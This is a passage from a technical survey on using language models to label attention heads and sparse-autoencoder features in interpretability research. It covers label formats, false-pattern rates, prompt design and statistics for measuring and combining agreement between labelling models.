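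Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, sort the features of a sparse autoencoder into six broad categories: topic, entity, grammar, pragmatic context, polysemantic (several unrelated meanings) and noise. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few active parts. They show the labelling model sentences instead of tokens. A category like "topic" gives almost no information about an individual feature, so they also ask for a free label of three or four words. This combination would work for heads too, since heads can be counted by category and the free label keeps the detail.

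Narrower categories are more informative, but the right one may be missing. *From Weights to Concepts* matches the singular vectors of heads in CLIP, the image–text model, to a large pool of short phrases. The paper gives the example of a vector that represents a red apple when the pool contains only "red" and "apple". Picking the nearest phrase then gives half the meaning, and the label doesn't show that the other half is missing.

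The paper addresses this by describing each vector as a weighted sum of several phrases. If phrases are chosen only for how well they rebuild the vector, the set can be hard to interpret, so the method also rewards phrases that resemble those already chosen. For one vector, the four phrases with the largest weights were "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors" and "scarlet reds", which almost anyone would shorten to "red". The reward makes such descriptions easier to read, but it also creates part of their coherence, so a coherent set of phrases is weaker evidence of a single theme than it appears to be.

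*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a label format between categories and free text. Its labels combine basic elements, which stand for linguistic or semantic patterns, with modifiers that add context, join elements or express quantity. For features in language models, these labels were as accurate as ordinary descriptions, but shorter and more consistent. A format like this could be useful for attention heads because the labeller must state whether the tokens share a spelling or a meaning, which a free label such as "ant" does not specify.

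### Free description

In free description, the labelling model reads the list and describes what the items seem to have in common. It can name themes that nobody anticipated. Beren Millidge and Sid Black used a language model in 2022 to interpret the projected singular vectors of heads, but Elhelo and Geva object that this approach ignores which inputs lead to which outputs. Their own MAPS pipeline keeps that information by listing 30 source tokens for each head, with five targets each. They give these 30 lines to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and ask for one sentence about the source tokens and one about the pattern in the mappings, or the word "Unclear".

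They ran this on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern in 62% of them. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in the early and last layers. In a sample of 107 heads with descriptions, 38% of the patterns were semantic, 36% were algorithmic (such as capitalising a word), and 26% were linguistic (such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition").

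GPT-4o was asked to answer "Unclear" when it found no clear pattern, but it sometimes wrote a sentence saying so instead. Elhelo and Geva therefore counted every response containing the letters "clear" as finding no pattern. That rule also catches responses that describe "a clear pattern" or contain the word "nuclear". As Elhelo and Geva note, the method gives an upper limit on the share of heads without a detected pattern, so 62% is a lower limit on the share with one.

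#### Checking the descriptions against people

To evaluate the descriptions, Elhelo and Geva had five graduate students review 272 of the heads, 138 from Pythia 6.9B and 134 from GPT-2 XL. For each head, the students saw the 30 lines and GPT-4o's description. They judged whether there was a pattern and, if GPT-4o had described it, how precise the description was. A pattern had to be apparent in at least 20 of the 30 lines, and a theme among the source tokens alone did not count.

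For 80% of the heads, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of the errors, it described a pattern that the students could not see. When a pattern was visible, it gave a description 95% of the time, and the students rated fewer than 2% of the descriptions "poor".

The 80% figure hides how lopsided the errors are. Elhelo and Geva don't report how often GPT-4o described a pattern when there was none, but their numbers allow an estimate:

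- Errors made up 20% of all heads. Of these, 13% were missed patterns, which is 2.6% of all heads.
- GPT-4o missed 5% of the visible patterns. If 5% of the visible patterns equals 2.6% of all heads, about 52% of heads had a visible pattern.
- The remaining errors, 17.4% of all heads, were descriptions without a visible pattern. Dividing by the 48% of heads that had none gives a false-pattern rate of about 36%.
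- In total, GPT-4o described a pattern in 0.95 × 52% + 17.4%, or about 67% of heads. About 26% of these descriptions lacked visible support.

In numbers of heads, this comes to roughly:

| | GPT-4o described a pattern | GPT-4o found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students saw a pattern | 134 | 7 | 141 |
| Students saw none | 47 | 84 | 131 |
| Total | 181 | 91 | 272 |

These figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. If each percentage is off by up to half a point, the false-pattern rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 46%, and the share of descriptions without visible support has a narrower range of 23% to 29%. The estimate that GPT-4o described a pattern in 67% of the sample is reasonably close to the 62% that Elhelo and Geva counted across all heads.

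So GPT-4o rarely missed a pattern, but it was bad at recognising when there was none. Its "Unclear" answers were fairly trustworthy, since only about 7 of 91 were wrong, but its descriptions were much less trustworthy.

Some of the 47 unsupported descriptions may reflect real patterns. The students had a threshold of 20 lines, but the prompt gave GPT-4o none. If 12 of the 30 lines mapped words to their plurals, GPT-4o could correctly describe that pattern and the students could correctly reject it. The prompt also asked GPT-4o to describe the source tokens, but the students did not accept a theme in those tokens as a pattern. However, the students could see GPT-4o's description, which may have helped them notice patterns they would not have found alone. If so, the true rate of unsupported descriptions is higher than the estimate.

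#### Why false patterns are common

Even a random list often contains a partial pattern. Suppose a labelling model can recognise 1,000 themes, each covering 1% of the vocabulary. A random list of ten tokens has about a 0.011% chance of containing at least three from one particular theme, but about an 11% chance of containing at least three from at least one of the 1,000 themes. Choosing the label after seeing the list therefore makes a chance match much more likely. Matching avoids this problem because the researcher names the theme beforehand. A strict threshold also avoids most of it, because random lists practically never contain seven tokens from the same theme.

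How much to trust a label also depends on how common real patterns are. If v is the share of heads with a visible pattern, h the share of those that get a description, and f the false-pattern rate, then

share of descriptions without support = f(1 − v) / (f(1 − v) + hv)

With h = 0.95 and f = 0.36, this is 9% in a layer where 80% of heads have a pattern and 60% where 20% do. These figures are only illustrative, since f probably varies between layers. In some early layers, GPT-4o described a pattern in only about 20% of heads, so f must be below 0.36 there. Still, Elhelo and Geva report that patterns were rarer and descriptions less accurate in the lower layers, so labels for early heads deserve more suspicion.

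#### Newer labelling models

All of these results are from 2024 and concern a single labelling model. No one appears to have repeated the human study with a newer model, so the 36% is not an estimate for current models.

The closest recent evidence comes from Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave people and nine language models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, tasks that psychologists use to study how people perceive patterns in unrelated facts. In one task, participants read 18 good and 8 bad reports about one animal community and 9 good and 4 bad about another, then chose a teammate from one of them. The ratio of good to bad reports was the same, but most models chose the first community significantly more than half the time. People showed no significant preference at the 1% level. The models also tended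 to infer causes behind ambiguous events more than people did.

This suggests that over-reading did not disappear with GPT-4o, but it doesn't tell us much about token lists. Preferring the community with more reports may be a sensible way to break a tie. Mai and colleagues also excluded answers in which a model declined to choose, whereas for labelling we need to know how often a model declines when it should. A researcher can measure this by mixing lists of random tokens in with the real ones and counting how many of the random lists get a label.

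### How the prompt shapes the label

Researchers often report the labelling model and leave the prompt for an appendix, but the prompt defines what counts as a good answer. Four parts of the prompt matter most.

#### Examples

The MAPS prompt includes two examples, a group of related source tokens ("water", "ice" and "freeze") and a word mapped to its first letter ("fire" to "f"). These examples clarify the task, but they may also bias a labelling model towards themes and letter patterns over, say, the grammatical role of a word. With only one version of the prompt, we can't tell how much the examples influenced the mix of semantic, algorithmic and linguistic patterns. Labelling a sample of heads again with different examples would show how much.

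The question put to the labelling model can also steer its answer. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) includes a prompt for describing neurons, the individual units of feed-forward layers. The prompt gives the model texts that activate the neuron, along with the neuron's top and bottom tokens, and asks how the tokens relate to the activations. This assumes that they are related, but in many cases they may not be, because a neuron can respond to one thing and promote another.

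#### Level of detail

Most lists fit several labels, some broader than others. In Pythia 6.9B, head 13 in layer 22 maps "periodontal" to "dental", "retinal" to "eye", "psori" to "skin" and "ACL" to "knee". GPT-4o wrote that the mappings associate anatomical or medical terms with related medical terminology. This description is correct, but it would also fit a head that maps diseases to drugs. The label "maps a medical term to the part of the body it concerns" is more useful, and it fits most of the lines that Elhelo and Geva print, though not the one that maps "scalp" to "brain".

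Broad labels make different components look the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks weight matrices into smaller components and lists the ones most closely aligned with each head. For one head, the three most aligned components of the value weights have these labels:

- "punctuation, syntax, and formatting tokens"
- "fires on punctuation and symbols"
- "fires on punctuation, delimiters, and structural boundaries"

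Either the three components do nearly the same thing, or the labels are too coarse to show how they differ. One can't tell which from the labels alone, but one could show a labelling model all three sets of evidence side by side and ask for the differences.

Some prompts are designed to elicit more detail. The neuron prompt in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* limits the description to 50 words and forbids generic phrases such as "various textual patterns". Shin and Kim's prompt asks for the most specific common thread possible. These instructions help when the items have something specific in common. Otherwise, a vague answer is often accurate, and a labelling model that isn't allowed to give one is likely to name a detail that only a few items share. A prompt that asks for specificity should therefore also let the model abstain.

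#### Source tokens and suppressed tokens

Source tokens can change the label completely, as with the head that maps days to months. Head 3 in layer 15 of Pythia 6.9B mostly promotes years, and the source tokens show that the years fit the input. For "Roosevelt", the head promotes years from 1930 to 1943, and for "afka", the end of "Kafka", it promotes years from 1903 to 1916. Given both the source tokens and the promoted tokens, GPT-4o described the head as linking historical figures and events to relevant years.

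Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a similar case, in which a feature is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. Both facts are needed to infer that the feature promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Across thousands of features and neurons, labels based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, while labels based on promoted tokens were better at predicting how it changes the model's output. Labels based on both usually did best.

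Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not study attention heads, whose inputs are harder to summarise because a head reads from many positions. But the lesson probably applies to heads too, so a label based only on a top-k list should be worded as a description of what the head writes.

If all 30 source tokens are medical terms but their targets are unrelated, a labelling model may call the head "medical" even though the head writes nothing medical. The MAPS prompt reduces this risk by having separate fields for the source tokens and the mapping.

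Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the 50 lowest tokens as well as the 50 highest, to cover suppressed tokens. A prompt with both lists has to state which is which, or the labelling model may merge them into one theme.

#### Abstention

A labelling model that has no way to abstain will produce a label for every list. The neuron prompt that bans vague phrases gives the model no way to abstain. One sentence of the MAPS prompt allows the answer "Unclear". Shin and Kim instruct GPT-4o mini to check first whether the items belong together, to answer "Unlabelable" if they do not, and not to force a label on a weak or ambiguous pattern.

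Even this prompt groups token lists with no clear theme together with lists that have two, and researchers should keep these cases apart. Under the prompt, the model is to file unlabelable features as either "noise" or "polysemantic", but a list with two clear themes, such as months and colours, should get two labels.

Another approach is to decide whether a list merits a label before showing it to a labelling model. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe features without a labelling model. They keep only tokens whose scores are far above the vocabulary average, merge different forms of the same word and use the remaining words as the description. Their threshold is 4 standard deviations above the average for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Llama-3.2-1B. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would pass by chance, and usually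 none of Llama's 128,000. When no token passes, the method gives no description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues caution that the promoted tokens can be noisy and that they have no way to validate them, so they treat that part of a description as optional. A similar threshold could be used to choose which heads' lists to send to a labelling model.

If a labelling model decides whether a token list has a pattern, the prompt should define what counts as one. The prompt could also instruct the model to list which tokens fit its label and which do not. A program could then count them and reject any label that covers fewer than, say, seven of ten. The label "companies" would cover only one of the five tokens " Quiz", " company", "itors", " ce" and " URI", so the program would record an abstention.

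## Measuring agreement between labelling models and combining their labels

A researcher can check a label by giving the same token list to other labelling models and comparing the labels they produce. Measuring agreement requires a rule for when two labels count as the same and a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Even high agreement is weak evidence that a label is right if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

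### When two labels count as the same

Suppose three models label the five-token list headed by " cities", which comes from the prompt "The capital city of Japan is". They answer "cities", "places" and "Japanese geography". Only a model that also saw the prompt would be likely to give the third answer, since none of the five tokens refers to Japan. Whether the models agree depends on how we compare their labels.

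An exact match compares text character by character, so it counts the three labels as different. It would also separate "cities" from "words for cities". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "the FBI" and "F.B.I.", which name the same agency but fail an exact match with "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Looser text rules create false matches. For example, a rule that accepts any shared word would match "capital cities" with "capital letters".

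Mapping each label to a fixed category removes differences of wording. If "geography" is a category, the labels "cities", "Japanese geography" and "places" all go into it, and the models agree completely. If the categories are "settlements", "countries and regions" and "other", then "cities" goes into the first and "Japanese geography" probably into the second, while "places" fits either. The choice of categories therefore partly determines the measured agreement, since merging two categories can only raise the percentage or leave it unchanged.

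An embedding model turns each label into a vector, and two labels count as the same if the cosine between their vectors exceeds a cutoff. These vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that opposites such as "hot" and "cold", and related words such as "cat" and "dog", can therefore score as high as true synonyms. "Promotes city names" and "suppresses city names" would probably also score high, although they describe opposite effects. Our three labels all concern geography, so the result would depend mainly on the cutoff.

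The measured agreement would also depend on the embedding model. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), people judged which of two pairs of descriptions was closer in meaning. The embedding model Ada agreed with them 83.6% of the time, compared with 66.1% for SBERT and 64.8% for CLIP.

Vague labels raise similarity whichever embedding model is used, as *SAEExplainer* (2026) found with the broad descriptions of sparse autoencoder features on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts automatic labels. If two labelling models both answer "various common words", they agree perfectly, but their label gives almost no information about the attention head.

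A judge model can read both labels and decide whether they mean the same thing. Judge models are good at the related task of grading free-text answers against a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even the small Qwen3-4B did this with near-human consistency. In interpretability, *Position* (2025), a paper on whether separately trained sparse autoencoders find the same features, used GPT-4.1 to score how similar two feature descriptions were. But unlike a judge grading answers, a judge comparing labels has no question to determine which differences matter. It could reasonably reject "cities" and "places" as synonyms but accept them as compatible.

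We can make the comparison more precise with entailment, which here means that everything one label covers also falls under the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) used this to group a model's answers to a question, and required entailment in both directions. Every city is a place, but not every place is a city, so these two labels fail the test. If we read "Japanese geography" as "places in Japan", the methods give these results:

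| Method | "cities" and "places" | "cities" and "Japanese geography" | "places" and "Japanese geography" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Different | Different | Different |
| A broad category, "geography" | Same | Same | Same |
| Embedding similarity | Depends on the cutoff | Depends on the cutoff | Depends on the cutoff |
| Judge, entailment in either direction | Same | Different | Same |
| Judge, entailment in both directions | Different | Different | Different |

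A researcher could also compare labels by the tokens they fit, which none of these methods does. A judge model would mark which words in a shared test set fit each label, and the overlap between the two sets of marked words would show how much the labels differ. For example, "river" and "France" would fit "places" but not "cities". This needs more calls to the judge, but it distinguishes a broad label from a narrow one.

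### Agreement statistics

Percent agreement is the share of heads on which two models give the same label. It is easy to compute and explain, but Geijer, Båth and Wessman warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) that it overestimates agreement because it ignores agreement by chance. This matters especially in labelling heads, where "no pattern" may be by far the most common answer, because two models that both give that answer often will often agree by chance.

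Cohen's kappa, for two raters who put each item in exactly one category, corrects for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept its own rate for each category but assigned the categories at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two models label 100 heads. Both label 80 of the heads "no pattern", both name a pattern for 5, and only one names a pattern for the other 15.

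| | B names a pattern | B finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A names a pattern | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| A finds none | 7 | 80 | 87 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The models agree on 85% of heads. By chance, both would name a pattern on 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.56% of heads, and both would find none on 0.87 × 0.88 = 76.56%, so chance agreement is 78.12%. Therefore

κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31

The models achieved only 31% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. They name patterns about equally often, but mostly in different heads. The table counts agreement whenever both models name a pattern in a head, even if the patterns differ. If the models gave different labels to two of these five heads, percent agreement would fall to 83%. The 31% estimate is also imprecise because there are so few shared patterns, and the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about 5% to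 58%.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each category is. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 88% of the eyes, yet kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of their 53 shared verdicts were "yes". When Kowalska and colleagues split the shared verdicts evenly between "yes" and "no" and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Likewise, if our two models had both named a pattern on 42 heads and both found none on 43, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. It is therefore risky to compare kappas between layers where patterns are rare and layers where they are common.

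Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each category. In our example, agreement is 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 15), or 40%, for "pattern" and 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 15), or 91%, for "no pattern". Geijer and colleagues describe an alternative to kappa, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare categories. It gives 0.81 for the same table. Readers who saw only that number could not tell that the models disagree about most of the heads in which either finds a pattern. Printing the four counts avoids this problem and lets readers compute all these statistics themselves.

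#### More than two models

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters. If m models label a head and x_c of them choose category c, the agreement on that head is the share of pairs of models that match:

(Σ x_c² − m) / (m(m − 1))

For the labels "cities", "cities" and "places", the proportion of agreeing pairs is (4 + 1 − 3) / 6 = 1/3. Pₒ is the average of this proportion over all heads. Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all labels, and the formula for κ stays the same.

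*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the correction matters. Four language models labelled Bengali social media comments under instructions to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" in unclear cases. The models agreed often, but mainly on these fallback answers, and Fleiss' kappa for sarcasm was about zero. A rare category can lower kappa by itself, but the models also missed 75% of the sarcastic comments and 79% of the hateful ones in a human-calibrated reference set. An "Unclear" option in a prompt for labelling heads could also lead models to overuse the fallback answer. Elhelo and Geva's GPT-4o made the opposite error and described too many patterns, so researchers have to measure the direction of the bias for each model and prompt.

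Both kappas require mutually exclusive categories, so they don't suit a list that deserves two labels, such as "months" and "colours". Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, generalise Fleiss' kappa to such cases. For each category, they compare the rate at which pairs of raters agree on whether it applies with the rate expected by chance, then pool the results. They also extend the measure to nested categories, such as "cities" within "places".

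Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same head, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole study. Alpha works with any number of models and can handle missing labels, such as those caused by failed calls to a model. It also allows partial disagreement, so a researcher could count "cities" against "places" as 0.5 and "cities" against "verbs" as 1. An abstention is an answer, however, and should not count as a missing label. If we treated "no pattern" as missing in our example, only the five heads that both models labelled would remain, and all 15 disagreements would disappear.

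The intraclass correlation coefficient measures agreement on numerical ratings, such as how coherent a list is. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the heads. One version measures consistency and ignores constant differences between raters, while another measures absolute agreement. If one model rates three heads 2, 5 and 8 and another rates them 4, 7 and 10, consistency is 1 but absolute agreement is 0.82. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a gap between them shows that one rater systematically scores higher. Here the second model rates every head two points higher, so a researcher who keeps heads rated above 6 would keep one head using the first model's ratings and two using the second's.

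### Rules for combining labels

If several models have labelled each head, a researcher can keep a label that most of them support, or only one that all of them support. If three models all had the rates estimated for GPT-4o, with labels for 36% of patternless lists and 95% of real patterns, the outcomes would be:

| Rule | Patternless lists labelled, independent errors | Patternless lists labelled, coinciding errors | Real patterns labelled, independent errors |
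|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 36% | 36% | 95% |
| Majority | 30% | 36% | 99% |
| Unanimity | 5% | 36% | 86% |

A majority rule tolerates one bad answer per head and finds nearly every real pattern. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses this rule to grade short answers, with one judge model from each of three companies. But voting removes few errors when they are as common as 36%, even if they are independent. If each model's error rate were 10%, a majority would label only 2.8% of patternless lists. When the models write free descriptions, all three may also give different labels, leaving no majority.

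Unanimity removes most false patterns if errors are independent, but it loses one real pattern in seven. The loss grows with the number of models, and nine models with the same rates would unanimously label only 63% of the real patterns. The table counts any described pattern as a vote. Requiring the labels to match would exclude more false patterns, because models that report false patterns may report different ones, but it would also exclude correct labels that the matching method fails to recognise as the same.

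Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied judge models that compare two answers in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They also tested rules for combining votes that are stricter or more complicated than majority voting, including one that requires 75% of judges to agree. They trained a program to use 100 human-labelled examples to pick the best rule for a dataset. On eight new sets of factual claims, it picked majority voting every time. Majority voting is therefore a sensible default, but a sample of human labels is needed to show how well it works.

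#### Clustering phrases

Voting on free-text descriptions requires first grouping those that mean the same thing. A common procedure compares each new description with the existing groups, adds it to a group if entailment holds in both directions, and otherwise starts a new group. The largest group wins the vote. This keeps the detail of free-text descriptions, but someone still has to choose which one names the group.

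The groups can also depend on the order of the phrases. If entailment in one direction is enough for a match, "places" matches both "cities" and "Japanese geography", although those two do not match each other. All three labels may end up in one group if "places" comes first, but if it comes last, the other two are already in separate groups and it can join only one of them. *Semantic Uncertainty* acknowledges that even its two-way test is slightly inexact in practice, so the groups are not strictly unique, but reports that this rarely caused problems. Problems may be more common with short labels that have no question to give them context.

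*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes an alternative that gives every pair of phrases a graded similarity, so related phrases need not count as either identical or unrelated. This helps measure how much a set of labels varies, but it doesn't produce a single label. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared entailment and embedding methods for grouping answers with a person's grouping of the same answers, and neither method was better on every measure.

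#### Sending disagreements to a person

A person can settle the cases on which models disagree. To choose these cases, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, use normalised vote entropy:

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of the n models that chose label c. D is 0 if all models agree and 1 if they all differ. For "cities", "cities" and "places" it is 0.58.

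In one study, six models labelled 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions using an early set of written label definitions. Experts then labelled some of the utterances the models disagreed on most and explained their reasons, and a language model used their labels and explanations to rewrite the definitions. With the new definitions, models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with definitions the experts had refined over six months. Disagreement can therefore be a sign of an unclear prompt as well as a hard item. In head labelling, if models repeatedly split between "cities" and "places", the prompt may need to specify how broad a label to give.

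This rule uses human time efficiently, but if all the models agree on a wrong label, the person never sees it. In the example with 100 heads, the person would see the 15 disputed heads and none of the other 85. Adding a random sample of undisputed heads fixes this if the sample is large enough. If a person checks 30 of them and finds no mistakes, the true error rate among the undisputed heads could still be almost 10%.

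### Whether agreement shows that a label is right

If three models each invent a pattern in 36% of patternless lists, and their errors are independent, all three will do so in 0.36³, or about 5%, of them. A label that all three support would then very probably describe a real pattern. The rate is higher than 5% if one model's error on a list makes another model's error more likely. If the errors coincide completely, the rate is 36%, and the second and third models add no evidence.

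Labelling models are likely to make some of the same errors because they learn from similar text, see the same list, and usually receive the same prompt with the same examples. If a list without a real theme happens to contain three foods, all the models may notice the foods and give the same wrong label.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the excess must arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but shared errors mislead a panel of models whatever their cause. More accurate models shared more of their errors,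 even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Pairs of models differ greatly in how often they make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair. The choice of labelling models could therefore greatly affect how often they agree on a wrong label.

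#### Effective votes

Tasks in which models judge text are closer to labelling. For these, researchers often convert the average correlation ρ between judges' errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula gives n for n uncorrelated judges and 1 when the correlation ρ is 1. Adding more judges can't raise the result above 1/ρ. The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies, so it does not directly give the chance that a majority is right.

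*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per item. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. Changing the prompt or temperature made little difference.

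Hossain and colleagues found an even stronger correlation among recent models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to check labels for products in online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families.

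| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

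A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, although Kohli's panel did no better than its best judge. Greater independence does not guarantee better results. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding weaker open models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes because the two groups made different errors. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

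Correlation between labels also affects significance tests. If ten models label 100 heads, the sample is 100 heads, not 1,000 independent labels. Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference between two sets of answers in up to 28% more of their samples when they treated every vote as independent than when they counted each item once.

#### What unanimity is worth

We can use these correlations to estimate what lies between 5% and 36%. If two models each invent a pattern with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both do so with probability

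p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model invents a pattern in 36% of patternless lists (p = 0.36), two models both do so in 13% of them when their errors are uncorrelated, and in 26% at the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. For three models, the result also depends on how the errors cluster. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard choice that allows some lists to be more misleading than others, all three invent a pattern in about 21% of patternless lists at the same correlation.

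If about half of all lists have no pattern, requiring the models to agree unanimously would cut the share of unsupported descriptions from GPT-4o's 26% to 5% if their errors were independent, but only to about 18% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. That correlation comes from tasks other than reading token lists, so the correlation in a labelling study could be higher or lower.

When models all contradict people, though, the people are sometimes wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. For six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. During the development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, many models gave the same unlisted answer to some questions, and it turned out to be a valid synonym. A pattern that every labelling model reports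 and human reviewers miss is therefore worth rechecking.

A judge model may also share the errors of the models it checks. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A high score on an automatic test doesn't guarantee that a label is correct either. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that automatic descriptions of a model's parts can score well even on random structure.

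Top-k lists from random vectors show how often a model reads too much into a list, and they can also show how far the errors of several models overlap. If three models each label 72 of 200 such lists (36%), all three would label about 9 of the same lists if their errors were independent, and the same 72 if their errors fully coincided. The actual count shows how well requiring all three to agree would filter out false labels with that prompt, at least on lists that don't come from a head.

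## How labels change when the labelling model changes

No published study appears to have given the same top-k lists from a language model's heads to several labelling models and compared the resulting labels. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from heads in models that process images, from SAE features, and from tasks outside interpretability in which language models name groups of things. These studies suggest that labels change with the labelling model, but often change at least as much with the evidence given to that model.

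When Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the prompt "The plural of mouse is", the top five tokens for head 24 in layer 22 were " fewer", a Czech word for "number", a Ukrainian word for "years", " number" and " plural". A labelling model could reasonably label this list "quantity", "grammatical number" or "no clear pattern". If two models gave different labels, the difference between the models might be the cause, but the same model might also give a different label on a second try, or after reading the word "plural" in the prompt.

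### Language-model heads

Researchers have usually labelled attention heads with only one language model. Elhelo and Geva labelled heads' token mappings with GPT-4o. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used GPT-4 to explain heads in GPT-2, but showed it texts instead of token lists. Some of the texts made a head activate a neuron that predicts a particular word, and others did not. One head, for example, was active when the next word was "as" in phrases like "as early". GPT-4 often explained such heads well when the two groups of texts clearly differed, but the paper did not compare its explanations with those of a second model.

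Yang and colleagues' check of their preset terms comes closer, because three models from different companies wrote the terms, and each model's terms picked out comparable heads. However, the models only listed words for known tasks and never saw a head's tokens, so they could agree that "firm" is a word for a company and still disagree about what " fewer", " number" and " plural" have in common.

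### CLIP heads

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) used several language models to study heads in CLIP, an image–text model. They started from an existing algorithm that finds five short image descriptions for each head in the last four layers. They labelled five heads by hand, and ChatGPT labelled the rest using these as examples. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet then judged whether each description fitted its head's label. A head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of its descriptions, from 0 to 5, that all three models accepted.

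| Head | ChatGPT's label | What the five descriptions mention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 11 | People | Playful siblings, a young person, three people, a woman, a man | 5 |
| Layer 11, head 0 | Locations | Monument Valley, a majestic animal, Andorra, Fiji, a prairie grouse | 3 |
| Layer 21, head 6 | Professions | Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion, an animal trainer, a leg | 0 or 1 |

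To check the judges, one author assessed 100 descriptions from three CLIP models. Cohen's kappa between the author and the judges ranged from 0.81 to 0.83, depending on the model. Agreement was high, but with so few descriptions each kappa could easily be off by 0.1 or more.

The author and the judges only assessed whether a description fits a label that ChatGPT had already chosen. No other model proposed a label, so the study can't show how much the labels depend on ChatGPT. In the last row of the table, "professions" fits at most one of the five descriptions, but "human activities" would arguably fit three or four. Changing the label could therefore raise the head's score from 1 to 4 without any change in the head or the judges. A label as broad as "things people photograph" might score 5, but we would learn almost nothing from it.

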